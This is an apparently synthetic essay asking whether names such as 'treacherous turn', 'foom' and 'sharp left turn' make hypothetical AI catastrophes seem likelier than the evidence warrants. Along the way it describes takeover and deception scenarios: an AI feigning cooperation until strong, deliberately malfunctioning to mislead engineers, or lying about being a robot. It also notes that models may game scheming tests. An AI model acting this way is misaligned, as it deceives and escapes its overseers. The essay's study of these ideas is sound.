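# Does Naming a Hypothetical AI Catastrophe Make It Seem Real?

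## The claim that naming a catastrophe makes it seem real

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have coined short names for disasters that nobody has observed. For example, an AI might behave well while it is weak, then turn on its overseers once it is strong enough to win. Specialists usually call this "the treacherous turn", a name that leaves out the "might". A reader new to the term could take it for a measured phenomenon like the greenhouse effect. Some critics think that people who pick up such names come to see the events as established phenomena, and so give them a higher probability than the arguments support. The pseudonymous blogger whales (2017) argued more generally, in *Against naming things, and so on*, that people treat their named ideas "as more concrete than they are". Other writers defend names as tools for thinking.

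Call a hypothesized event with a short, widely repeated name a *named scenario*. Three of them come up constantly in arguments about AI risk.

### Treacherous turn, foom, sharp left turn

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) introduced the treacherous turn through a story. In the story, years of experience with driverless vehicles and military robots teach everyone that smarter machines are safer. A team then tests a new, general AI in a closed environment, finds it cooperative, and lets it out, with fatal results. "We may call the phenomenon the treacherous turn", Bostrom wrote. He defined it as a weak AI cooperating, more and more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning and pursue its own goals. The AI need not have planned this from the start. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it might give excellent service until it becomes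 clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier.

*Foom* means a very fast rise of an AI from roughly human to far superhuman ability, typically because the AI keeps improving its own design. The word comes from a blog debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson, the skeptic, used "AI Go Foom" as the heading for his summary of Yudkowsky's view that a single computer could go in days from below human intelligence to smart enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the growth curve of a self-improving AI would be either flat or "FOOM", depending on whether the AI had passed a certain threshold. A few weeks later he listed foom among his positions, adding that his argument would still hold if it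 took two years rather than a week. It is uncertain who coined the word. A commenter on *Anti FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, could find no earlier use than a Hanson post of November 2008. The idea is much older than the word, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts its account of the idea with a 1965 paper by I. J. Good.

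The term *sharp left turn* dates from a 2022 forum post, *A central AI alignment problem*, by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Alignment here means how well what an AI pursues matches what its makers want it to pursue. Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it trained on, but that its alignment will fail to carry over. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but once people became clever enough to reason about that aim directly, they invented condoms. Soares thinks an AI could take a sharp left turn with or without self-improvement, so the term is not a synonym for foom.

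All three names refer to predictions, though the predictions were made with different degrees of confidence. Bostrom wrote of "how it could be the case" that smarter machines become more dangerous past some point. Yudkowsky qualified his remarks on the speed of foom with "if it happens at all". Soares was the most direct, calling the wide generalization of abilities "a thing I predict will happen". People still dispute the rest of his claim. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the argument, includes the opposing argument that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do.

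"Treacherous turn" and "foom" are names for kinds of event. Bostrom wrote of "a treacherous turn" and Hanson of "a foom that took two years", and there could be several of either, or none. "The Singularity" is closer to the proper name of a single event, like Waterloo. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that "we cannot prevent the Singularity", meaning a single change that he expected to follow from the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. The capital letter and "the" make it natural to ask when the event will come, while it is still easy to ask whether "a treacherous turn" will ever happen. If names do distort judgment, there is some reason to expect "the Singularity" to distort it more than "foom" does, and a result about one sort of name may not apply to the other.

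### Feeling, belief and too much belief

In philosophy, a *credence* is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person gives to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference talk, is less confident that the talk will go well, and strongly disbelieves that it will be about the Mongol Empire.

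People can assign probabilities to claims, but "the treacherous turn" is only a name. Someone can consistently be 30% confident that an AI will make a treacherous turn before 2050 and 80% confident that an AI with hostile goals would make one if it ever became strong enough. Bostrom's definition has the second, conditional form. When a researcher says she believes in the treacherous turn, she may mean the conditional claim, while her listeners think she is saying how likely the event is. The name makes this confusion easy because it leaves out the "if". This problem is different from the one the critics describe, because it is a misunderstanding about which question someone has answered.

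A credence is also not a feeling. The philosopher Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, distinguishes what a person believes from her emotions about it and from how well justified she is in believing it, and he puts credence in the same family of attitudes as belief. To a nervous passenger in turbulence, a crash can feel very real, yet if asked to bet she would put the chance at one in millions. A smoker can fully accept the statistics on lung cancer and feel nothing. Neither example settles whether the person's credence fits the evidence they have. "Naming a catastrophe makes it seem real" could therefore mean that the name changes the feeling, that it changes the credence, or that it pushes the credence too high, and only the third meaning criticizes anyone's reasoning.

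### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody has observed the event.
2. Somebody gives it a short name, and other people repeat the name.
3. People who know the name feel that the event is more established than they would if they had met the same description without the name.
4. Because of that feeling, they raise their credence that the event will happen.
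5. The rise is larger than their evidence warrants.

The argument can break down after any of the first four steps. First, many unobserved events never get a name. In the same passage on the treacherous turn, Bostrom describes an AI that malfunctions on purpose, in a way that leads its engineers to draw a comforting but false lesson. They shut it down and put more trust in the next system, which has similar goals and a better chance of achieving them. This scenario is at least as alarming as the one with the electrodes, but Bostrom gave it no name of its own.

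A name can also spread without making the thing it names feel established. Writers can use the name and still hedge. *Treacherous Turn*, plex's entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, defines the turn as "a hypothetical event". Some names may well make a catastrophe seem less real. Foom sounds like a noise from a comic book, which is roughly the complaint behind the forum post about cute pet names. A commenter there replied with Brexit and junk bonds, silly names for things that people came to take very seriously. Both sides assume that the choice of name affects how seriously people take the thing, but they disagree about the direction.

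A name may make a catastrophe feel established without making people think it more likely. *Foom & Doom 1*, a post by a writer who is closer to accepting the foom scenario than most colleagues are, says that the vast majority of AI safety researchers place it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". These researchers know the word "foom" as well as anybody does, so a name can be famous among people who do not believe in the thing it describes. But this is one person's impression of the field, and the same researchers might have rated the scenario even lower if it had never had a name.

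### Why a name can be evidence

Finally, a name could raise someone's credence in a catastrophe without misleading them. People name what they want to refer to again, often because someone has thought about the idea, found it plausible and argued for it. A newcomer who learns that specialists have a name for an event has therefore learned something about the event.

How much a reader should raise her estimate when she learns that an event has a name depends on how much likelier the name was to arise if the event is coming than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by that ratio. Suppose she reads a one-line description of an event and gives it a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that names are twice as likely to arise for events that will happen as for events that won't. When she learns the name, her odds should rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Staying at 10% would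 be an error, but so would jumping to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, which would treat the ratio as six instead of two. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ratio for AI scenarios. In effect, the critics claim that people act as if it were higher than it is.

A name may be only modest evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Specialists name events because of their stakes as well as their likelihood, and an event with a 1% chance of ending civilization would deserve a name. Hanson told Yudkowsky that he approved of someone working on such scenarios "even if the chances of it happening are rather small". People also name scenarios they doubt; the earliest known use of "foom" is by a man who was arguing against it. A reader who has worked through Soares's post and knows how confident he is learns almost nothing more from the phrase "sharp left turn", because her estimate already reflects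 his reasons for coining it. Similarly, repetition adds less evidence than it appears to, because ten people who all took the phrase from that post are not ten independent sources.

On the other hand, someone who has never thought about an event has in practice been treating its probability as zero. If a name first prompts her to look at the arguments, her credence may rise a lot, and the entire rise may be a correction. An observer would see the belief follow the name whether the arguments or the name alone had persuaded her.

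### What would count as evidence for each step

People can tell whether an event has happened only if its definition is precise enough to recognize it by. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects rival definitions, including one that Paul Christiano gave in 2018 for a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition to advanced AI. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A fast takeoff is any other case. Anyone can check this against economic statistics. Foom has no such threshold, so two people could watch the same two years of progress and disagree about whether it had happened. A treacherous turn can be confused with near misses. If a weak AI deceives its examiners in a test, that might make a later treacherous turn more likely, but it is not one itself, because the definition requires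 an AI strong enough to strike.

The spread of a name is the easiest thing to document, using dated texts and counts of use. The feeling the name produces is much harder to establish, and texts alone are a poor guide to it. For example, Soares first wrote that there would be "some sort of 'sharp left turn'", with quotation marks and a hedge, and in his next post wrote of "the sharp left turn". This change is weak evidence that he had begun to treat a hypothesis as a fact, because writers of English normally change from "a" to "the" once the reader knows what they are talking about, and the full title of the first post already included "the sharp left turn".

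Better evidence would come from giving two groups of people the same description, adding the name for only one group, and asking both how well established the event seems. The difference between their answers is a *label effect*. The description has to be the same because its content can distort judgment even without a name. For example, Hanson remarked in an exchange about seizing unlimited power that people overestimate the likelihood of a story because it is dramatic.

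Measuring credence would require the groups to give probabilities, and the size of the gap would matter as much as its existence. A shift from 20% to 21% could be real without changing anyone's decisions. Surveys that find more belief among people who know the names are weaker evidence, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read the forums where the names circulate.

Showing that the rise is excessive requires a standard for what the credence should have been, and an event without precedent has no record of frequencies to provide one. Researchers could instead study hazards outside AI that do have such a record. Alternatively, an experimenter could invent a name, tell participants that she drew it from a hat, and see whether they still give the event a higher probability than people who read only the description. If they do, the increase is unjustified, because a name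 chosen at random is not evidence about the event.

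## What AI researchers have said for and against the claim

The oldest complaint about misleading names in AI is about computer programs, not catastrophes. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and people still quote the memo in arguments about AI risk. Since then, several people who work on AI or write about it have said that names misled them or their colleagues, while others have replied that the harm is small. Most of them were not talking about named scenarios, so it is unclear how far their remarks apply to those.

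### Names for programs

McDermott accepted naming a routine after its purpose when programmers already know how to achieve that purpose. Someone who writes a routine called SORT knows what sorting is and can check that the routine does it. But nobody in 1976 knew how to write a program that understands. A researcher who called his main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what he needed to prove, and McDermott thought the researcher might mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott wanted him to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott also allowed names that describe what the code does. If the researcher's theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network of nodes, he can call the routine NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, and readers can judge the theory.

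McDermott also criticized his own work. Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, used the word "contexts" for multiple databases. He called this choice dumb because it implied that a program could easily understand a sentence in context. He also guessed that machine translation researchers might still have been getting government money if they had called their work "word-by-word text manipulation". The remark was a jibe rather than a finding, but it suggests that an ambitious name may raise hopes so high that the disappointment does lasting damage.

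The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what programmers hope their code does. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the term to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. She found it unsurprising that people then credit a high-scoring program with the skill itself.

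Only half of McDermott's remedy works for a hypothetical catastrophe. A writer could call the treacherous turn S17, give Bostrom's definition, and see whether readers still find it plausible. But a programmer can also run G0034 and watch what it does, which nobody can do with a treacherous turn. Calling a program UNDERSTAND implies that an existing program has an ability, whereas using the term "the treacherous turn" implies nothing about any existing system.

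Still, the arguments for such scenarios use many of the kind of words McDermott criticized. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AIs with the old attempts to teach language to apes, advises caution with the word "deception". An AI deceives someone only if it misleads them while having an accurate picture of the truth itself. If experimenters apply the word to any false statement by a model, readers may take the results for early signs of a treacherous turn. The word used for the evidence would then be what misleads them, and the name of the catastrophe might be harmless.

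### Names for ideas

*Against naming things, and so on*, a 2017 post by the blogger whales, replies to another blogger's advice to give ideas memorable names and lists nine hazards of doing so. The eighth is *reification*, treating an idea, model or hypothesis as if it were an existing thing. According to whales, people come to treat a named idea as if it had one meaning for everyone, had causal powers, were unchanging and binary, and were part of the world rather than part of somebody's description of it.

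Some of this could plausibly happen to a named scenario. Two people who both say "foom" may wrongly assume that they mean the same speed. Someone who treats the idea as binary will ask whether foom will happen and forget the many rates of growth in between. But a person could make both mistakes without becoming more confident that an AI will improve itself quickly. As a tentative example, whales gave "double crux", a method for working through disagreements, which readers kept treating as a fixed procedure although its teachers meant it as practice for certain mental habits. The method exists, so those readers had not come to believe in something unreal.

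Two other items on the list are closer to the critics' argument about AI. One is that a name can stick even when the analysis behind it is wrong. The other is that readers remember a post's title and forget its qualifications, so they could forget that the post only said something might happen.

A critic in the comments replied that whales had used a series of named concepts to argue against naming, and considered this a real refutation. The reply does show that names are useful, but whales had not denied that, and a useful tool can still bias the people who use it. Although the critic favored naming things, they granted that many of the hazards were real. They suspected, for example, that the label "akrasia", meaning action against one's own better judgment, had changed how people behave, because many had taken it as a license to get less done.

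Another commenter thought that complicated arguments are extremely hard to make without names, and suggested marking new names as temporary until the people who coined them are sure of the distinctions behind them. The commenter thought philosophers' labels like "Proposition D" went too far because they describe nothing, and preferred Yudkowsky's suggestion of putting a word like "magical" in front of a name for something one cannot yet explain. whales mostly agreed, but wanted names to be disposable, not just provisional.

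A temporary name helps only if people keep treating it as temporary, but Soares had dropped the quotation marks around "sharp left turn" by his next post.

### Attention without evidence

Yudkowsky defended foom against Hanson in 2008 and published a related warning, *Privileging the Hypothesis*, within about a year of that debate. He imagined a town of a million people where the police have no clues to a murder. One detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it, and two colleagues name personal enemies. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair. Mortimer is the only suspect with brown hair, so the police conclude that he did it. If half the town has brown hair, the witness's report raises the chance that Mortimer is guilty only from one in a million to two in a million.

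Yudkowsky used bits to measure the evidence the police had skipped, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. If one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only another 4 to reach better than even odds of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to decide which possibilities deserve individual attention. He wrote that when there are many possible answers, attention without evidence is "more than halfway to belief without evidence".

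Critics of named scenarios could use this argument almost unchanged. Advanced AI might turn out in many ways, and a memorable phrase can bring one of them to everybody's attention. But Yudkowsky's detectives are misled by attention, and a long description with no name could attract just as much of it. The detectives also make a mistake only because they have no evidence against Mortimer when they first mention him. Defenders of the treacherous turn think they have an argument, namely that a weak AI with hostile goals does better by waiting. The sharp left turn is harder to defend this way, because Soares introduced the phrase while, in his words, "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". A reader who took away only that passage would have a hypothesis to think about and few reasons to believe it.

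Yudkowsky named the detectives' mistake and asked readers to tell him if it already had an official name, so he evidently did not think naming something was harmful in itself.

### Whether the arguments survive a change of words

The fullest application of McDermott's complaint to AI risk is a 2024 post by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, *Dreams of AI alignment*. Turner listed about two dozen expressions that he thought distort people's thinking, mostly technical words for AI systems and their training, such as "reward", "agent", "optimization pressure" and "power-seeking". Foom, the treacherous turn and the sharp left turn are not on the list, so the post applies to the names of events only by extension. If "reward" can mislead people who know the mathematics behind it, a phrase with no mathematics behind it might mislead them more. But "reward" is risky because of its everyday meaning,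 which "foom" doesn't have.

The word "reward" shows how the distortion is supposed to work. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a model does, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the score a reward. The everyday word suggests something the model wants, which makes it easy to imagine an AI seizing control of the computer that issues the scores. Turner thinks this gets the causation backwards. The score changes the model, but the resulting model will probably not pursue the score.

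He then made a much stronger claim, that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" consists of subtle word games. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the two claims were separate issues. He agreed that many terms are suggestive and that this is bad, and believed most of the relevant people agreed. But he did not think the better arguments for AI risk depend on those terms.

Turner and Greenblatt disagreed about researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover, and neither persuaded the other. Turner thought Cotra relied heavily on the word "reward" in predicting what the AI would end up pursuing. Greenblatt answered that she could replace it with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still hold. He also pointed out that Cotra had discussed the ambiguity herself and had argued that an uprising would eventually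 maximize reward on most readings of the word.

Greenblatt's substitution is McDermott's G0034 test applied to an argument, and the named scenarios mostly pass it. Replacing "treacherous turn" with its definition in Bostrom's book would not affect the reasoning about why a weak AI would cooperate. But this only shows that a reader *could* reach the conclusion without the name. A particular reader may have accepted it because the phrase was familiar, without following the reasoning. So Greenblatt could be right that the arguments don't depend on the names, and the critics could still be right that many people believe the conclusions because of the names.

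Several other replies to Turner discussed how to handle suggestive words. One commenter wanted people to criticize arguments and leave vocabulary alone. This commenter reported using "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, without being confused about it, and did not want to add a disclaimer every time. The commenter argued that if a word leads someone to a bad inference, a critic should be able to spell out what the word means and point to the faulty step. Turner replied that he had not inferred confusion from word choice alone.

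Another researcher proposed asking for an example whenever someone uses a suggestive term. For instance, a speaker who says that unbounded optimization "wants to take over the world" might describe a powerful AI trying to make as many left shoes as possible. It could always make more shoes by taking any resources it has not yet used. The listener can then dispute something definite, such as whether any AI like the current ones would want things in that sense. The same request would probably help with a named scenario, because someone who has to describe a particular sharp left turn must say which abilities generalized, what the AI was pursuing and why its overseers failed to notice. But a researcher who liked the idea reported that general instructions to give examples do not seem to work very well, and that the examples people produce often contain more suggestive terms.

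Replacing a word with a precise phrase may make an idea seem more settled than it is, just as a name can. One commenter objected that researchers understand nearly everything on Turner's list very poorly. "Trained by reinforcement learning" is more exact than "agency", but people who take it as a definition of agency may stop noticing that they still lack a definition.

One charge of reification in the discussion was about "goal-directed optimizers". A commenter compared people who worry about them, while admitting they aren't sure what those are, to someone who points at a blank spot on a map and says a dragon lives there, but doesn't know what a dragon is. Another replied that AI agents are already well described as pursuing goals, if rather stupidly. That answers part of the charge, but it leaves open whether future systems will pursue, across many situations, goals that nobody gave them,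 as the frightening scenarios require.

Somebody also observed that people find these names more or less apt depending on what they already think about AI. Optimists consider the names biased, while pessimists consider them useful metaphors that a few people take too literally. They can't settle this disagreement by examining the names, because whether the names mislead people depends on how dangerous AI is.

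### "Sharp left turn" and "p(doom)"

A few remarks concern the names of catastrophes. One researcher, replying to Turner, wrote that the sharp left turn "seems to be primarily communicated via metaphor and cryptic sayings". The researcher blamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, but suspected that people there had better mental models than they had managed to convey. The researcher had seen the confusion mostly in newcomers, and much less often in senior people or anyone who had worked a lot with real AI models. The researcher attributed this partly to recruitment, saying that in much of the field very junior people recruit even more junior people, often in short conversations where a suggestive phrase replaces a long argument.

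*Sharp Left Turn* also supports this, although it defends Soares's post. It objects that people usually take the name to mean only that abilities have generalized more than alignment. It interprets the name as a more specific account, held by some people at MIRI, of the dynamics that might produce such a system. If so, people who report high confidence in "the sharp left turn" may be confident only in the general claim. That would overstate support for Soares's view, because a specific mechanism cannot be more probable than the general pattern it implies. The confusion would also mean that some people who reject "the sharp left turn" have never considered what he meant.

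The writer John David Pressman makes a different complaint about "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. He says the term never seemed to match any specific belief he held. In private he sometimes gave 12%, with the caveat that "doom" combined several things. He now distinguishes seven, including a world in which people no longer need each other because machines satisfy every human desire better, a long decline in population as cheap machines replace soldiers and workers, and extermination by a successor species. He regards some of the outcomes people call doom as less bad than death and others as worse. The outcomes also overlap, so someone argued out of one fear moves on to the next.

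Pressman complains that the word led him to give a number when there was no single claim for it to describe, but he does not say that the word raised his credence. He thinks people then use such numbers for political purposes, and illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in 1900. A man who gives a 20% chance of doom from the greenhouse effect is told that he must therefore support a ban on industrial machinery, and looks reckless when he refuses. His estimate committed him to very little, because nobody had said which outcome it referred to, how it would come about or what could be done in the meantime. Pressman decided to stop giving a p(doom) in public, at least until he had explained these distinctions.

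### The charge that critics reify AI too

In 2026 some academic critics extended the charge of reification to public talk about AI as a whole. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that "AI" has no single referent. People use it for computational methods, individual models, applications, research programs and speculative future systems, often switching between them without saying so. Even protesters who attack "AI" as one increasingly independent agent therefore help to create the impression that such an agent exists. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this suits the companies that sell the technology, because a product that could destroy civilization must be very powerful.

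Their evidence is mainly about how people use the word "AI". They describe protest posters that show killer robots alongside surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, and laws that define AI in incompatible ways. This shows that people use the word loosely, but not that the loose usage makes anyone think a catastrophe is more likely. The heads of AI companies have also publicly warned of catastrophe, and their warnings could make people more likely to believe in one whatever the technology was called. Some kinds of AI could be dangerous even though the word is loose, just as tanks are dangerous even though "vehicle" also covers tricycles.

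*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) comes closer to discussing a named event. It treats the singularity itself as less worrying than institutions acting as though it had already happened and handing important decisions to systems that are still limited and brittle. That is a mistake about the present, and someone could make it while thinking the singularity unlikely. The paper traces the mistake to the view that AI is one self-contained substance, so the word "singularity" is at most part of the cause.

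People can also be misled without any special name. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a visual puzzle and lied about being a robot. Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, set it up with an account and given it a false identity. The OpenAI document that first published the story also left this out. The audience gasped at one telling, which suggests that a story that leaves out such details can alarm people even without a catchy name.

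### People who say it happened to them

Nearly everyone in these arguments thinks that somebody else is confused, so admissions of confusion are better evidence than accusations. Turner counted himself among those who had read the old warnings about suggestive names and been misled by such names anyway. A commenter on his post said that the phrase "human-level knowledge" had biased their own thinking about how people could supervise advanced AI. According to the commenter, different measures of how difficult a task is for humans correlate at only about 0.05 to 0.3, so "human difficulty" may not be a single thing.

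A commenter who goes by mesaoptimizer admits to having made the same error "dozens of times", treating an intuitive notion such as "optimization pressure" as if it were the actual process by which training adjusts a model. Noticing this left the commenter "somewhat more optimistic and uncertain", a change in the direction that the critics would predict. The username is a technical term for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and the commenter no longer endorses that concept as a way of thinking about alignment. But the words responsible for the error were technical ones, and mesaoptimizer had also come to value vague terms because they can hold information that people would otherwise lose.

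It is hard to know how far to trust even a sincere report of this kind. People who change their minds after reading an essay on misleading words have a ready explanation for the change, and they cannot check it by forming their views again without the words. The comments under such an essay are also a poor sample, because they are likely to leave out both readers who were misled without noticing and readers who were never misled. The number of people affected could therefore be much larger or much smaller than the number of admissions suggests. If the mistake spreads because people defer to senior researchers, as mesaoptimizer suspects it may, several admissions could trace back to one person's confusion.

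The admissions make it hard to argue that the worry is only a way of insulting opponents, but they don't show how large the effect is, because none of these people put a number on the change. "Somewhat more optimistic" could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or to 58%. Pressman did give a figure, but he did not say what figure he would have given for one precisely described catastrophe instead of "doom".

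## Reification in the philosophy of science and language

The researchers who say that words misled them are describing the oldest form of reification, a mistake that philosophers knew well by the nineteenth century. In his annotated edition of his father James's *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, John Stuart Mill wrote of a strong tendency to believe that "whatever receives a name must be an entity or being". He added that when people could not find the entity, they did not conclude that there was none, but imagined something mysterious, too lofty for the senses to perceive.

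### From words to things

Mill was thinking of words like "species" and "number". A species, on his father's account, is only a kind of general word, such as "ox", but philosophers had long taken "species" for the name of a reality beyond the physical world. A treacherous turn, if it ever happened, would be a concrete event that happened to particular people on a particular day. Still, Mill's remark about people who cannot find the entity suggests a complaint about the scenario. Years of good behavior by AI systems do little to refute it, because in Bostrom's definition the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. That is a real difficulty, but it comes from the definition, and the scenario would be just as hard to refute without a name.

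Elsewhere in the notes, Mill discussed names for possibilities. When people say that a sheet of white paper is still on the table in a room they have left, he said, they mean that they would see it again if they went back. He thought that such dependable possibilities need a special name, to distinguish them from vague ones that experience gives nobody a reason to expect. But he warned that once people have the name, they take it for the name of a separate thing, and eventually the possibilities seem more real to them than what they actually see and feel. Critics make a similar claim about AI, that a name leads people to treat a hypothetical as a thing. But the AI hypothetical lacks the kind of support that Mill's example has, because people can't keep making hostile AIs powerful to see what they do, the way they can go back and look at the paper.

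James Mill identified belief with a strong association between ideas. His son, John Stuart Mill, disagreed because people who have weighed the evidence on a question can often still picture both answers easily, although they believe only one. If he was right, a name could make a catastrophe very easy to picture without changing how likely a careful reader thinks it is.

In *A System of Logic*, Mill also complained that nearly every word for "whatever exists" suggests a substance, even though feelings exist and are not substances. The modern phrase "foom is a thing" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that foom happens, or only that people talk about it.

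The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead described a different kind of reification in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). He defined the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" as "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His main example was the seventeenth-century picture of the world as pieces of matter, each simply in a certain place at a certain instant. Scientists had arrived at this picture by leaving things out, and it worked so well that they took it for a full description of nature. Whitehead argued that if each instant is complete in itself, nothing in the present refers to any other time, so observing nature gives no reason to trust the law of gravitation tomorrow. He admitted that science needed the picture, and he denied that people who use an abstraction must mistake it for the concrete.

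Foom depends on an abstraction of this sort. Saying that an AI will rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability puts ability on a single scale, although real AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This simplification may be harmless. Psychologists have argued about a very similar one for decades.

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of reifying *g*, the general intelligence factor, by mistaking a mathematical summary for something in people's heads. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis condenses such correlations into a few numbers. If every pair among four tests correlates at 0.5, the best single summary score accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4, or about 63%, of the variation in results. This figure is the same whether one property of the brain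 affects all four tests or each test draws on its own mixture of many small, overlapping skills. Gould also pointed out that researchers could summarize the same correlations with several separate abilities and no *g*.

*The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (Quillette, 2019), which is openly hostile to Gould, describes scholars who rejected this account. The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that Gould attacked positions no intelligence researcher held, and John Carroll argued that Gould misunderstood the purpose of factor analysis. Whoever was right about *g*, Jensen's complaint is a useful warning for critics of AI terminology. To establish reification, a critic has to show that someone not only used a noun but also drew a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

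### Shorthand or posited thing?

In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl proposed a distinction that helps with such disputes. An *intervening variable* is shorthand for relations among observations. Electrical resistance is an example, if it means only voltage divided by current, so a statement about resistance can be wrong only if the measurements of voltage or current are wrong. A *hypothetical construct* is something that a theory says exists although nobody has observed it directly, as with the electron when physicists first proposed it. All the measurements that led physicists to electrons could have been correct even if there were no electrons.

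MacCorquodale and Meehl considered both kinds of term legitimate, but they objected to writers who slid from one to the other. Psychoanalysts, for example, would introduce "libido" as a label for certain strivings, then write about it as if it were a fluid that could build up behind a dam. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity*, a history of these ideas, connects them with an older contrast between causes that physically exist and "useful fictions". It traces this contrast through the influence of Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger. A named scenario could also serve as a useful fiction. An engineer could design every safeguard as though the AI were going to turn on its overseers, without having any view on how likely this is.

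The treacherous turn is a forecast. It is not an intervening variable, because nobody has observed any turns to summarize. It does not quite fit the definition of a hypothetical construct either, since psychologists posit those to explain behavior they have already recorded. Some versions of the forecast do include a hypothetical construct, a hostile aim that the AI conceals while it is weak. This aim would exist before the turn, so researchers could look for it. In Bostrom's story about the electrodes, they would find no hostile aim, because the AI really wants to make its sponsor happy.

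According to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), when researchers have no fully adequate criterion for the quality a psychological test is meant to measure, they have to investigate what the test does measure. Nobody has such a criterion for concealed hostility in an AI, so a model might score low on a test of "scheming" because it is honest, because it is bad at scheming, or because it recognized the test.

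Foom could be either kind of term. If someone defines it as a tenfold rise in some measure of ability within a month, it is shorthand for measurements. If they mean the self-improvement that produces the rise, it is a posited process. An observer could easily shift from the first meaning to the second by seeing a steep curve, calling it foom, and then explaining the curve by saying that the AI is fooming.

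### What "the" takes for granted

Grammar can also make a hypothetical event sound real. Bertrand Russell analysed the sentence "The present King of France is bald", spoken when France has no king. As Plėšnys explains in *Two Theories of Names*, Russell took the speaker to claim that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. The claim is false because there is no such king. P. F. Strawson objected in *On Referring* (1950) that the speaker assumes the king's existence rather than asserting it. He thought that without a king, the question of whether the claim is true does not arise. Such assumptions are called *existential presuppositions*.

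One way to detect a presupposition is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question. "The King of France is not bald" and "Is the King of France bald?" both still assume that there is a king. Someone who denies "There is a king of France, and he is bald" does not assume that there is one.

Listeners usually don't challenge a remark's presuppositions. If a colleague says that she has to pick up her sister at six, nobody asks her to prove that she has a sister. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), David Lewis called this *accommodation*. If a remark needs a certain assumption to make sense, the assumption normally comes into force as soon as somebody makes the remark, provided that nobody objects. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where the score doesn't adjust to fit what players do. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at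 three.

A newcomer at a seminar on AI risk might accommodate the treacherous turn in the same way. But accommodation has limits. People accept a sister they hadn't heard of, but they would probably interrupt a colleague who said she had to pick up her giraffe. Most outsiders would probably question a treacherous turn too, though a student who assumes that everyone else has read the arguments may accept it. A listener can also go along with an assumption during a conversation without believing it, as people do when they discuss the motives of Sherlock Holmes.

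How much a speaker takes for granted depends on the rest of the sentence, as these examples show.

| Wording | Denial | Does the speaker assume that the event will happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A treacherous turn could happen. | A treacherous turn could not happen. | No |
| The treacherous turn is a hypothesis. | The treacherous turn is not a hypothesis. | No; the phrase refers to an idea |
| The treacherous turn will be sudden. | The treacherous turn will not be sudden. | Often, but the sentence is ambiguous |
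| After the treacherous turn, the AI will control the servers. | After the treacherous turn, the AI will not control the servers. | Yes |
| If there is a treacherous turn, the AI will control the servers after it. | If there is a treacherous turn, the AI will not control the servers after it. | No |

"The treacherous turn" can carry a presupposition only when it is used in a sentence, and even there "the" can introduce a kind instead of a particular event. People can say that the unicorn has a single horn without implying that unicorns exist, and "the treacherous turn will be sudden" may only describe what such turns would be like. Counting every "the" in the literature on AI risk as a sign of reification would therefore greatly overstate how often it occurs.

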